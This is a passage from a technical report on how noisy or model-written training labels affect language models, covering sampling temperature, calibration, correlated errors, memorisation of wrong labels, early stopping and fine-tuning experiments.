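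Sampling at temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the student is wrong 40% of the time in both cases. Sampling at temperature T divides every score by T before softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so the right answer's probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69 if the teacher repeats one mistake, and 0.36 / (0.36 + 3 × 0.018) = 0.87 under random noise.

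| How the student answers | Right answers, random noise | Right answers, one repeated mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 87% | 69% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.25 | 99% | 84% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 100% |

The two datasets have the same noise rate and would give the same result at either extreme. Between the extremes, the repeated mistake does more harm because it is more common than any one of the three scattered mistakes.

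When an answer has several tokens, the bottom row also needs each token of the right answer to be the most likely one given the tokens before it, because models usually pick the most likely next token. Suppose a question asks for an average, and 40% of its labels are 12.33, the right answer, while 13.1, 13.2 and 13.5 make up 20% each. The right answer is twice as common as any other, but 60% of the labels start with 13. A student that picks the most likely token each time starts with 13 and gets the question wrong. Sampling many complete answers and taking the most common one would avoid this, but it takes more compute.

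### Probabilities that no longer match accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 60% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.6 should be correct. Label noise breaks this match. In the example with random noise, the student gives its most likely answer a probability of only 0.6, even though that answer is always right. The student is instead calibrated to the teacher's labels, because a new label from the same teacher would agree with its answer 60% of the time.

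*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the relation for two answers:

q = (1 − e₀ − e₁) · c + e

Here e₀ and e₁ are the chances of a flip into each of the two answers, and the final e is the chance of a flip into the answer in question. If 20% of the labels flip in each direction, an answer that is certainly correct gets a probability of 0.8 and one that is certainly wrong gets 0.2. All the student's probabilities lie between those two values, so it is underconfident.

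Repeated mistakes can also make a student overconfident. If the teacher gives the wrong answer B 70% of the time, the student assigns B a probability of 0.7.

Test scores suffer from the same distortion if the test labels come from the same teacher. Toner and Storkey illustrate this with eight web images that a search had collected as chihuahuas, half of which were really muffins. A classifier that recognised every chihuahua would score only 50%. For random noise they give a linear relation:

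measured error = η + (1 − Kη/(K − 1)) · true error

With four possible answers and 40% of test labels wrong at random, a perfect student scores 60%, still higher than the roughly 55% scored by a student with a true error rate of 10%. But if the teacher repeats its mistakes, the worse student can score higher. When 70% of the labels for a question are the same wrong answer, a student that copies the mistake agrees with 70% of the test labels, while a student that answers correctly agrees with 30%.

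### How a student can beat its teacher

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform every expert it learned from. At temperature 1, this is impossible if all the experts answer the same questions equally often. The model's distribution is then the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores. If three experts are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model will be right 70% of the time.

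At a low temperature the student gives the answer that most of the experts' labels support, which amounts to a majority vote. One expert is enough if it usually gives the right answer and otherwise picks at random. Several experts also work if each knows one subject and guesses at random in the others, because the guesses spread out while the expert's correct answers add up. (The formula in *Transcendence* applies the temperature to the probabilities rather than to the scores, so it gives different values at middling temperatures from the table above. Both versions settle on the likeliest answer as the temperature approaches zero.)

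Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models nearly always picked the move they gave the highest probability, those with the 1000 and 1300 limits played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model with the 1500 limit did not outperform the players it was trained on.

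For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. This fits the idea that most players avoid any particular blunder, although each player blunders somewhere.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because the players in its training data made less varied moves, and they measured less variety in that dataset. However, they measured this only in positions that came up often, mainly in openings and endgames. Stronger players also agree more because they find more of the good moves, so lower variety doesn't by itself show that they share their mistakes.

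Most middle-game positions in these experiments appear only once in the data, so the vote is seldom literal. A language model's training questions often appear only once too. In both cases, any averaging has to happen across similar inputs. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the student learns from the teacher's predicted probabilities. The student can correct a mislabelled example if enough similar examples have correct labels. Above some noise level, still below one half, too many similar examples are mislabelled and the student stops making these corrections.

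### Errors that don't average out

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested independent errors directly. The researchers invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of these facts. For each of the remaining facts, an expert held a false belief in which a randomly chosen person or place replaced the correct one. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 10 million paragraphs by these experts.

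A model trained on answers from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%. About 20 experts give the correct answer for any given fact, and the other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the errors are close to random label noise at a rate of 80%.

The number of experts matters because each expert repeats its own false beliefs in every paragraph. More text from the same expert only adds copies of the same errors. The same is true of a single teacher model that repeats its mistakes.

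Abreu and colleagues accept that real experts often share misconceptions, which a vote can't remove. But they describe another way a student can do better, if people write more about subjects they know. Suppose 80 people out of 100 share a false belief and the other 20 know the truth. If everyone writes one answer, false answers outnumber true ones 80 to 20. If the 20 knowledgeable people write ten answers each, true answers outnumber false ones 200 to 80. The impossibility result for temperature 1 assumes that every source contributes equally, so it no longer applies, and a student could beat its sources even without a low temperature. Builders could imitate this by taking more data from each teacher in its strongest subjects, though they would need some outside check to know which subjects those are.

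Using several teacher models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Wrong answer keys may again explain some of this agreement.

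*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A student that learned equally from all 15 models and gave its likeliest answer would reproduce the result of that vote.

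*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem.

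Human crowds do better on this measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters usually fall between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. The chess players in *Transcendence* may therefore be a much better source of training data than a group of language models.

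Voting also works worst on the problems where a student has most to learn. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) sampled eight attempts from the model Qwen3-4B on each problem and kept the 9,218 problems on which no more than six attempts agreed. On 28% of these, no answer reached half of the attempts. On the rest, the most common answer was right only 69% of the time. Agreement is low partly because the problems were selected for it, but these are also the problems on which better labels could teach the model something.

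### The cost in extra data

Even when the right answer leads, a student needs more labels to detect a small lead. Take a question with two possible answers and n labels, each of which is wrong with probability η independently of the others. On average the right labels outnumber the wrong ones by n(1 − 2η). Chance moves this lead up or down by a standard deviation of 2√(nη(1 − η)), which is never more than √n. For the lead to stay reliably above zero, it has to be some fixed multiple m of √n. Setting n(1 − 2η) = m√n and solving for n gives

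n = m² / (1 − 2η)²

The required number of labels therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². It is 2.8 times its η = 0 value at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. The estimate is cautious at low noise, since one label is enough if the teacher never makes mistakes. By exact calculation, a majority vote needs 13 labels at 20% noise and about 130 at 40% to be right 99% of the time.

The same factor appears when a model learns a general rule from many different questions. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a rule that gives the wrong answer on a share ε of the inputs. With random flips, it disagrees with the labels at a rate of

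ε(1 − η) + (1 − ε)η = η + ε(1 − 2η)

The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, where η is the noise rate. Suppose the faulty rule is wrong on 10% of the inputs. With clean labels, it disagrees with 10% of the labels and the correct rule disagrees with none. At 40% noise, the figures are 42% and 40%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2 and the learner needs about 25 times as many examples to detect it. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the analysis to a broad class of rules. It proves that a number of examples proportional to 1/(½ − η)² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better.

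With more than two possible answers, the amount of data needed also depends on how the errors are distributed among the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues measure the fraction of the right answer's lead that remains after noise, and their error bound implies that the data needed grows as one over the square of that fraction. In the four-answer example with 40% noise, the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.467 if the errors are random and to 0.2 if the teacher repeats one mistake. By this bound, the repeated mistake requires about five times as much data as random errors.

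All of this assumes that the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If 70% of the labels on a question give the same wrong answer, more labels only make the student more certain of it. Errors chosen to do as much damage as possible are worse still. Angluin and Laird cite a proof that no learning method can reliably get its error rate below the rate of such malicious errors, whereas a learner can overcome random flips at any rate below one half.

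### Is maximum likelihood at fault?

Cross-entropy loss is infinite if the student gives any training label a probability of zero, so the student has to assign some probability to the teacher's mistakes. A training method that gave less weight to unlikely labels might keep the student from learning some of those mistakes.

Maximum likelihood recovers the distribution of the data it receives. If 30% of the labels are B, then 0.3 is the correct probability that the next label will be B. The mistake is to read 0.3 as the probability that B is the right answer, which assumes that the labels are correct.

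*Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (Gish, Silovsky and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same method recovers the clean distribution for two answers if the builder knows the noise rates and they don't vary with the input. In the transport example, 20% of the transport labels flip to housing and no housing labels flip to transport. The student's probability of 0.44 is 0.8 times the clean one, so dividing by 0.8 gives 0.55. The builder can instead leave the probability unchanged and lower the threshold for answering "transport" from 0.5 to 0.4. In the paper's simulations, keeping the threshold at 0.5 did little harm at low noise. At moderate noise it significantly reduced accuracy, even when flips in one direction were only modestly more common than flips in the other.

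Builders seldom know these rates for model-written answers, and they can't estimate them from the labels alone when the noise depends on the input. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to other methods. Suppose there are K possible answers and the labels carry no usable information about the right one on a share ε of the inputs. In the worst case, any method that sees only the noisy labels loses about ε(K − 1)/K in accuracy, the same as guessing at random on those inputs. A learner that ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels loses at most ε, apart from errors that shrink with more data. With four possible answers, these losses are 0.75ε and ε, so a cleverer method can do only slightly better unless it has outside information or makes a correct assumption about the noise.

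Their proof concerns the number of disagreements rather than cross-entropy, and it requires a model flexible enough to represent the best predictor of the noisy labels. Maximum likelihood is harder to defend when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the distribution of the labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Halbert White, 1982) showed that, as the data grows, the method still converges to the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the data among those the model can represent. That distribution may still be wrong about the quantities of interest.

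Minimizing a student's divergence from its teacher doesn't guarantee that the student's most likely answer is correct. Suppose a small model can't tell easy problems from hard ones, so it must choose the correct method with the same probability on both. The teacher chooses the wrong method on 10% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones. If 70% of the problems are easy, the correct method's overall share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the student's most likely choice is correct even on the hard problems. A student that could tell the two kinds apart would have copied the teacher's mistakes on the hard ones. If only 40% of the problems are easy, the share falls to 0.48, and the small model's most likely choice is wrong even on the easy problems.

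Misspecification can also remove the protection that normally comes from noise being random. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that, for a large family of standard losses, random noise can leave a linear model, which classifies an input by a weighted sum of its features, no better than guessing. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) notes that the family includes logistic regression, which is maximum likelihood for a linear model, and that any noise rate above zero is enough. The proof uses a specially constructed dataset in which a linear model could separate the clean answers perfectly. The failure disappears if the model is flexible enough.

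Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a different loss that random noise doesn't distort in this way. But *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) proves that minimising it can produce an error rate of one half even when every label is correct. So changing the loss can replace one failure with another if the model remains too limited.

Large language models are closer to the ideal case than linear models in that they are far more flexible. But this flexibility also lets them memorise individual labels. Most questions have only one label, so a student may reproduce a wrong answer exactly instead of averaging it with the answers to similar questions.

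## When a model memorises its wrong labels

Suppose a training set contains 100 similar questions, each appearing once and having two possible answers. Ninety are labelled correctly and ten incorrectly. A student that can't tell the questions apart does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time, as it would with unlimited data, for an average loss of 0.325. A large network can tell them apart because each question has some wording of its own. It can therefore give all 100 labels, including the ten wrong ones, a probability close to 1, which is a better solution under maximum likelihood because it brings the loss almost to zero.

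A model memorises a label when it fits the label through the details of one example instead of through a rule that also covers others. Unlimited data would make this impossible, because the model would repeatedly see the same question with the teacher's other answers.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how far memorisation can go. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, with a random one, so the labels had no relationship to the photos. They then trained ordinary image networks without changing any settings. One network, with about 33 parameters per training photo, reproduced 100% of the random labels. On new photos it was right 9.78% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

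On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. It still fitted about 90% with standard safeguards against overfitting, including dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and their error on new photos rose steadily with the share of random labels.

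The same networks do well on new photos when the labels are right, even though their size doesn't force them to find a general rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this as the central puzzle of the experiment. Part of the explanation is the order in which networks learn.

### The rule first, then the exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks still fitted the training labels poorly, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The researchers also measured the share of images whose predicted category would change if the pixels were altered by an unnoticeably small amount. That share rose sharply as the networks began to fit the noise, which suggests that they were bending the boundaries between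 categories around individual images.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues saw the same order on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random (*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, 2020). Early in training, the network predicted the true category for many of the mislabelled photos, but later it predicted their wrong labels.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss explains the change. If the student in the 100-question example starts with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, every label pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the 90 right labels push with a total of 45 and the ten wrong ones with 5. The student moves quickly towards the right answer. By the time its probability for the right answer reaches 0.9, each right label pushes with only 0.1 and each wrong one with 0.9. Both totals are now 9, so they cancel out and the general rule stops improving. But each mislabelled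 question now pushes nine times as hard as a correctly labelled one, and the student can lower the loss further by using any feature that distinguishes that question from the others.

Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear classifier, if the two categories are well separated and the number of input features is somewhat below the number of examples. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises at first, but with enough training the classifier memorises every wrong label.

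### Pretrained language models

Pretraining can put a long pause between learning the general pattern and memorising the wrong labels. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), Tänzer, Ruder and Rei fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They shuffled up to 50% of the labels at random and found three phases of training. In the first, fitting, scores on the training and validation data rose together. In the second, settling, neither score changed much. In the third, memorisation, the training score rose again while the validation score fell.

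During the settling phase, 30% label noise lowered BERT's validation score by only 0.9%. The phase was shorter with more noise, and it disappeared when the same network started from random parameters. A pretrained image network also had no settling phase and began memorising at once.

A model can memorise a few wrong labels and still answer other questions correctly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong sums. After 4,000 training steps, the model predicted the right first digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen their correct sums. After 5,000 steps, it began to memorise the wrong sums. By the end, it reproduced almost all the labels, right and wrong, and solved almost all new additions correctly.

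The researchers then read out the model's prediction at each layer. On the mislabelled additions, the prediction at layer 2 was the right digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong one about 10%. At layer 3 the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model was still computing the right digit, but then replaced it with the memorised one. Du and colleagues found similar results with 2% and 10% of the labels wrong, but they expect performance on new questions to collapse at some higher rate. Addition is also a favourable case, since one exact rule accounts for every correct label.

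### Flipped labels, typing errors and grammar errors

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong labels with other faults in the data. The researchers fine-tuned three models on judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways. A label flip reversed the judgement of a review, or replaced the correct answer or translation with an unrelated one. The other two methods added typing errors or grammar errors to the input and left the label unchanged.

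Label flips did by far the most harm, lowering 26 of the 27 scores. With one exception, typing and grammar errors moved no score by more than three points in either direction. The accuracies on the review task, with 40% of the examples corrupted, are typical:

| Model | Clean data | Label flips | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
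| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

The paper suggests that typing errors can even help a little, but most of the gains are too small to support this. The test set has only 1,000 reviews, so chance alone can move an accuracy of 94% by about 1.5 points. The comparison with flipped labels also favours the faulty inputs, because the loss covered only the answer. Models were therefore trained to reproduce the flipped labels but not the misspelt words. These results don't show that grammar errors in the answers are harmless.

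The label-flip results vary with the random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, and with which examples have their labels flipped. Repeating the Llama-2 run with three other seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The appendix indicates that GPT-2's score of 75.5% came from flipping labels on examples picked for their influence on training. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%.

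To locate the damage, the researchers compared the internal activity of models trained on clean and on corrupted data. The early layers stayed very similar, and the differences were mostly in later layers, which hold more information about the task. Attention, which sets how much weight each token gives to the others, changed little. On their similarity scale, where 1 means the same structure, models trained on flipped labels scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against the clean model, while two clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89.

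This fits the addition experiment, in which the wrong sums appeared only near the output. But the study didn't check whether the models had memorised particular flipped labels, so some of the change may come from the models learning a poorer general rule. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) searched for memorised labels in several language models and found that the layer at which the wrong label overtakes the original varies widely between tasks.

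### What speeds memorisation up

**Passes over the data.** A model can't learn an isolated wrong label from other examples, so it has to train on that label repeatedly. In the random-label experiments, networks started to fit the labels only after several passes, and could do so only because each photo kept the same random label throughout. BERT learned most of its training examples in the first passes, learned nothing new in the third and fourth, and then began to memorise the wrong labels.

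The **learning rate** sets the size of each training step. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, the guaranteed length of the early phase, in steps, is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate therefore gives about twice as many steps before memorisation, but doesn't prevent it. The proof covers a linear model trained with plain gradient descent, so it is only a rough guide to fine-tuning a language model.

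Ten copies of a wrong answer contribute ten times the gradient of one, so the model can memorise a mistake in fewer passes if several problem collections have copied it from each other. But when a teacher model generates sixteen different answers to one question, the input is identical each time, so the model being trained can't assign a separate answer to each copy of the question and has to learn how often each answer occurs. This restores the averaging, though only over that one teacher's mistakes.

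Larger networks memorise wrong labels in fewer passes, but this doesn't always reduce their accuracy more. On handwritten digits, Arpit and colleagues found that getting the best results from noisy data took a larger network. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network store the exceptions without disturbing the general pattern. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, they found no relation between size and accuracy. Training only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, didn't help GPT-2 on the review task, though it might be expected to leave less capacity for memorising errors. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% by this method and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

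The amount of pretraining may matter more than model size. Zhu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, compared versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on labels produced by simple rules. A version pretrained on about a million words fitted the rules' mistakes faster than the right answers. The original was pretrained on billions of words, and at first its predictions matched the right answers better than they matched the training labels. The million-word version also had fewer parameters, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

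A model memorises wrong labels with much less delay when the errors resemble each other. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), gradients from inconsistent wrong labels partly cancel out early in training, while those from a common pattern add up. The model can therefore learn a consistent mistake as early as it learns the correct answers.

In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5 mark the names in 5,885 news sentences. The labels had a noise level of 45.6%, mainly because GPT-3.5 marked many ordinary nouns as names. For comparison, they simulated errors that confused the same categories at the same rates but fell on random words. Fine-tuned models memorised the real errors from the start of training and the simulated ones late. Class-dependent noise with a matching transition matrix was therefore a poor substitute for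 a teacher's actual mistakes.

"Memorise" is a slightly misleading word for learning such errors, because they carry over to new inputs. A model that has learned to mark ordinary nouns as names will also do it in sentences it has never seen, whereas a model that has stored one wrong sum is wrong only about that sum.

### Stopping early

If a model learns the rule first and the exceptions later, the direct remedy is to stop training in between. In early stopping, a developer sets aside part of the data as a validation set, tests the model on it at regular intervals, and keeps the version with the best score. For BERT the exact moment hardly matters, because the settling phase lasts for several passes through the data. Zhu found that when 70% of the labels were randomised in a task of sorting news articles into four topics, BERT with early stopping alone lost only about ten points of accuracy.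 Four noise-handling methods, all more elaborate than early stopping, improved the best result by less than four points.

Stopping training before the model memorises the errors may also prevent it from learning correct facts that appear only once or twice, because a rare correct answer looks much like an isolated error. Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing one category of name and found that BERT needed at least 25 examples to predict that category at all, and about 100 to predict it well.

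Early stopping also can't help with errors that the model learns from the start. In Zhu's experiment with 70% random noise, a wrong label had a higher loss than a right one in about 96% of random pairings when training stopped. On news topics in Yorùbá and Hausa, where keyword rules had produced the labels, the figures were 77% and 65%. Chance would give 50%. The model was fitting those right and wrong labels at similar speeds, so there was no good time to stop.

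### Why the validation labels have to be right

The previous section showed that random noise below its limit narrows the measured gap between a better and a worse model but doesn't reverse it. A validation set with such noise can therefore still show when to stop training, and Zhu's 70% experiment relied on such a set.

Early stopping on noisy validation labels fails when the noise depends on the input. One rule in the Hausa and Yorùbá data gave the topic "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. Suppose 200 of 1,000 validation articles mention such a place but are about something else. A version of the model that gets every topic right agrees with 80% of the validation labels. A later version that has learned to copy the rule agrees with all of them, so early stopping picks the worse model. A held-out slice of a teacher model's answers has the same weakness, because it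 contains the teacher's systematic mistakes.

Zhu measured the effect by testing five training methods on eight English datasets labelled by rules. When Zhu used a clean validation set to choose the settings and stopping point, all five methods produced models more accurate than the rules. With a noisy validation set, the models were barely more accurate than the rules and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

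The clean set can be small, since about 30 examples per category were usually enough and adding more helped little. With four categories, the set has 120 examples, and a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about three percentage points. This is precise enough to show that a model has begun to copy the errors on a large scale, but not to reliably distinguish two versions with nearly equal accuracy.

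Zhu also asked whether clean examples are more useful for training than for validation. On most of the classification tasks, a model trained on ten clean examples per category and no noisy data matched or beat one of the strongest noise-handling methods, which had used the same examples only for validation. Plain fine-tuning on the noisy labels, followed by more fine-tuning on the clean ones, did as well as or better than the elaborate methods.

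The most useful clean examples were those that contradicted the noisy labels. Accuracy dropped substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the noisy ones, and it was generally best when about half did. A builder who can check only a few hundred of a teacher's answers should therefore look for questions the teacher probably got wrong. Zhu's tasks had short lists of categories, though, and a few dozen checked answers will cover much less of the range of possible errors in open-ended writing or long solutions.

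## How much accuracy wrong answers cost

In theory, wrong labels that agree with each other do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Khan and Misri tested this on Laya, the model that routes support tickets, with about 395 million parameters. Laya gives a probability to each option it can choose. Fine-tuning it on all 2,818 model-written labelled examples raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 86.9% on 1,065 test items.

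Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels alone. In one version, they chose the wrong labels at random. In the other, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong one, the label that models trained on the original data were most likely to confuse with it. For example, the mislabeled questions about logging in were all labeled as questions about passwords.

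| Training labels | Accuracy | Change in points | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | | +6.6 |
| 10% wrong at random | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% wrong at random | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% wrong at random | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20% changed to the most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 |

The two datasets with 20% noise each contained 548 wrong labels, but the confusable ones reduced accuracy more than twice as much as those in the other dataset. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because Khan and Misri used the test items to identify the most confusable options. They also didn't test a fixed but implausible wrong option, so the extra harm could come from the errors being consistent, plausible, or both.

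Each noisy result comes from a single training run. For 10% noise, the 95% interval runs from a 1.7-point drop in accuracy to a 1.4-point gain, so the run doesn't show that this much noise is harmless. It changed 8.1% of the test answers, less than the 9.5% that differed between two runs on the original labels when only the random seed changed. The larger drops are harder to attribute to chance, since four runs on the original labels all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. The test items came from the same generator as the training rows, so the drops could be different on real messages.

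The original labels contain some errors too. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 33 of these disagreements it had to choose among named options, and it picked the most confusable one 16 times (48%), compared with 27% expected by chance. Real errors in this data therefore seem more likely than random errors to be confusable, which is the more harmful kind. Even so, Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are all confusable.

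Noise also turned Laya from overconfident to underconfident, as the theory predicts. At 40% random noise, it was right 78% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of only 54%. A model whose probabilities matched the noisy labels would average around 50%. Part of the shift may come from Laya's trainer, which adjusts the temperature on a slice of the training rows that also had wrong labels. A company that sends uncertain tickets to a person would send too many. The usual measure of calibration error could fail to reveal this problem, because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It was 6.4% at 10% noise and 7.0% with the original labels.

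### Noisy rows or fewer rows

Checking labels usually means losing some rows, so a builder needs to know how many clean rows a noisy dataset is worth. Khan and Misri trained Laya on smaller portions of the original data and fitted a curve to the results. They then looked up how many clean rows would give the same accuracy as each noisy dataset:

| Noisy dataset | Accuracy | Equivalent number of clean rows |
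|---|---|---|
| 2,818 rows, 20% wrong at random | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 2,818 rows, 20% changed to the most confusable option | 79.4% | 455 |
| 1,413 rows, 20% wrong at random | 79.7% | 481 |

A perfect filter would delete the 548 wrong rows and leave 2,270 right ones. That should recover nearly all the lost accuracy, since Laya scored 87.0% with only 2,108 clean rows. A filter that also deletes many right rows can still help. By these estimates, if the errors are random noise, a filter that deletes all the wrong rows and half of the right ones would match the accuracy of training on the unfiltered data. If the errors are confusable, it could delete four-fifths of the right rows and still match it. This assumes that the filter deletes right rows at random, but a real one is likely to delete more of the difficult ones.

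Shrinking a noisy dataset without reducing its share of wrong answers lowers accuracy. With 20% random noise, Laya scored 79.7% when trained on half of the rows and 83.5% when trained on all of them. So a builder who can't tell right rows from wrong ones is better off keeping them all.

These conversions are rough because they depend on single noisy runs and a fitted curve, and two clean runs with 564 rows differed by more than two points. Khan and Misri trust only the order of magnitude. In the first row of the table, the noisy data is worth as much as a clean set 39% of its size, close to the 36% that the theoretical factor 1/(1 − 2η)² implies for questions with two possible answers. The match may be a coincidence, because most of Laya's questions have more options, and the theory predicts that wrong answers reduce the data's value less for those.

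### Multiple-choice questions and short answers

Earlier experiments on larger models cover a wider range of noise rates. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) built a dataset called FACO ("Falsity-Controllable") from about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, which most of them were, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and another for a randomly chosen wrong one, so Cho could set the share of wrong answers exactly.

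Cho fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 for five passes over the data. The table gives their average scores on a broad set of benchmarks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question.

| Wrong answers in training | LLaMA 1, average | LLaMA 1, MMLU | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.7% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
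| 25% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 52.1% | 48.1% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 50.1% | 39.4% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 48.0% | 26.5% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

The last score is the most surprising because it is below 25%, which a model that had lost its knowledge would get by guessing. LLaMA 2 most likely did worse because it could still identify many right answers and had learned to avoid them. When asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun and explained that the Sun provides heat and light. Cho describes this as learning to lie. A simpler explanation is that the right option was never the label, so maximum-likelihood training lowered its probability. LLaMA 2's MMLU score fell furthest between 75% and 100% noise, which fits the theoretical limit of 75% for random noise with four options.

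Further training on clean data restored most, but not all, of the lost performance. More passes over the faulty data steadily lowered scores only when every answer was wrong.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, found much larger drops in accuracy at similar noise rates. They propose a method for repairing noisy data, but they also measured accuracy without it. They split five datasets into training and test parts, corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for two passes over the data.

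| Test | Before fine-tuning | 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| ARC (school science) | 82.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| FPB (tone of financial news) | 75.5 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 34.9 |

The paper reports that 30% noise lowered the MMLU score by 8.9%, a relative figure equal to a drop of 5.8 points. The comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so the drop also includes any harm from fine-tuning itself, which can be considerable. In Cho's experiment, fine-tuning on clean data lowered LLaMA 2's score on ARC from 56.1% to 52.3%.

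### Direct advice from GPT-4o

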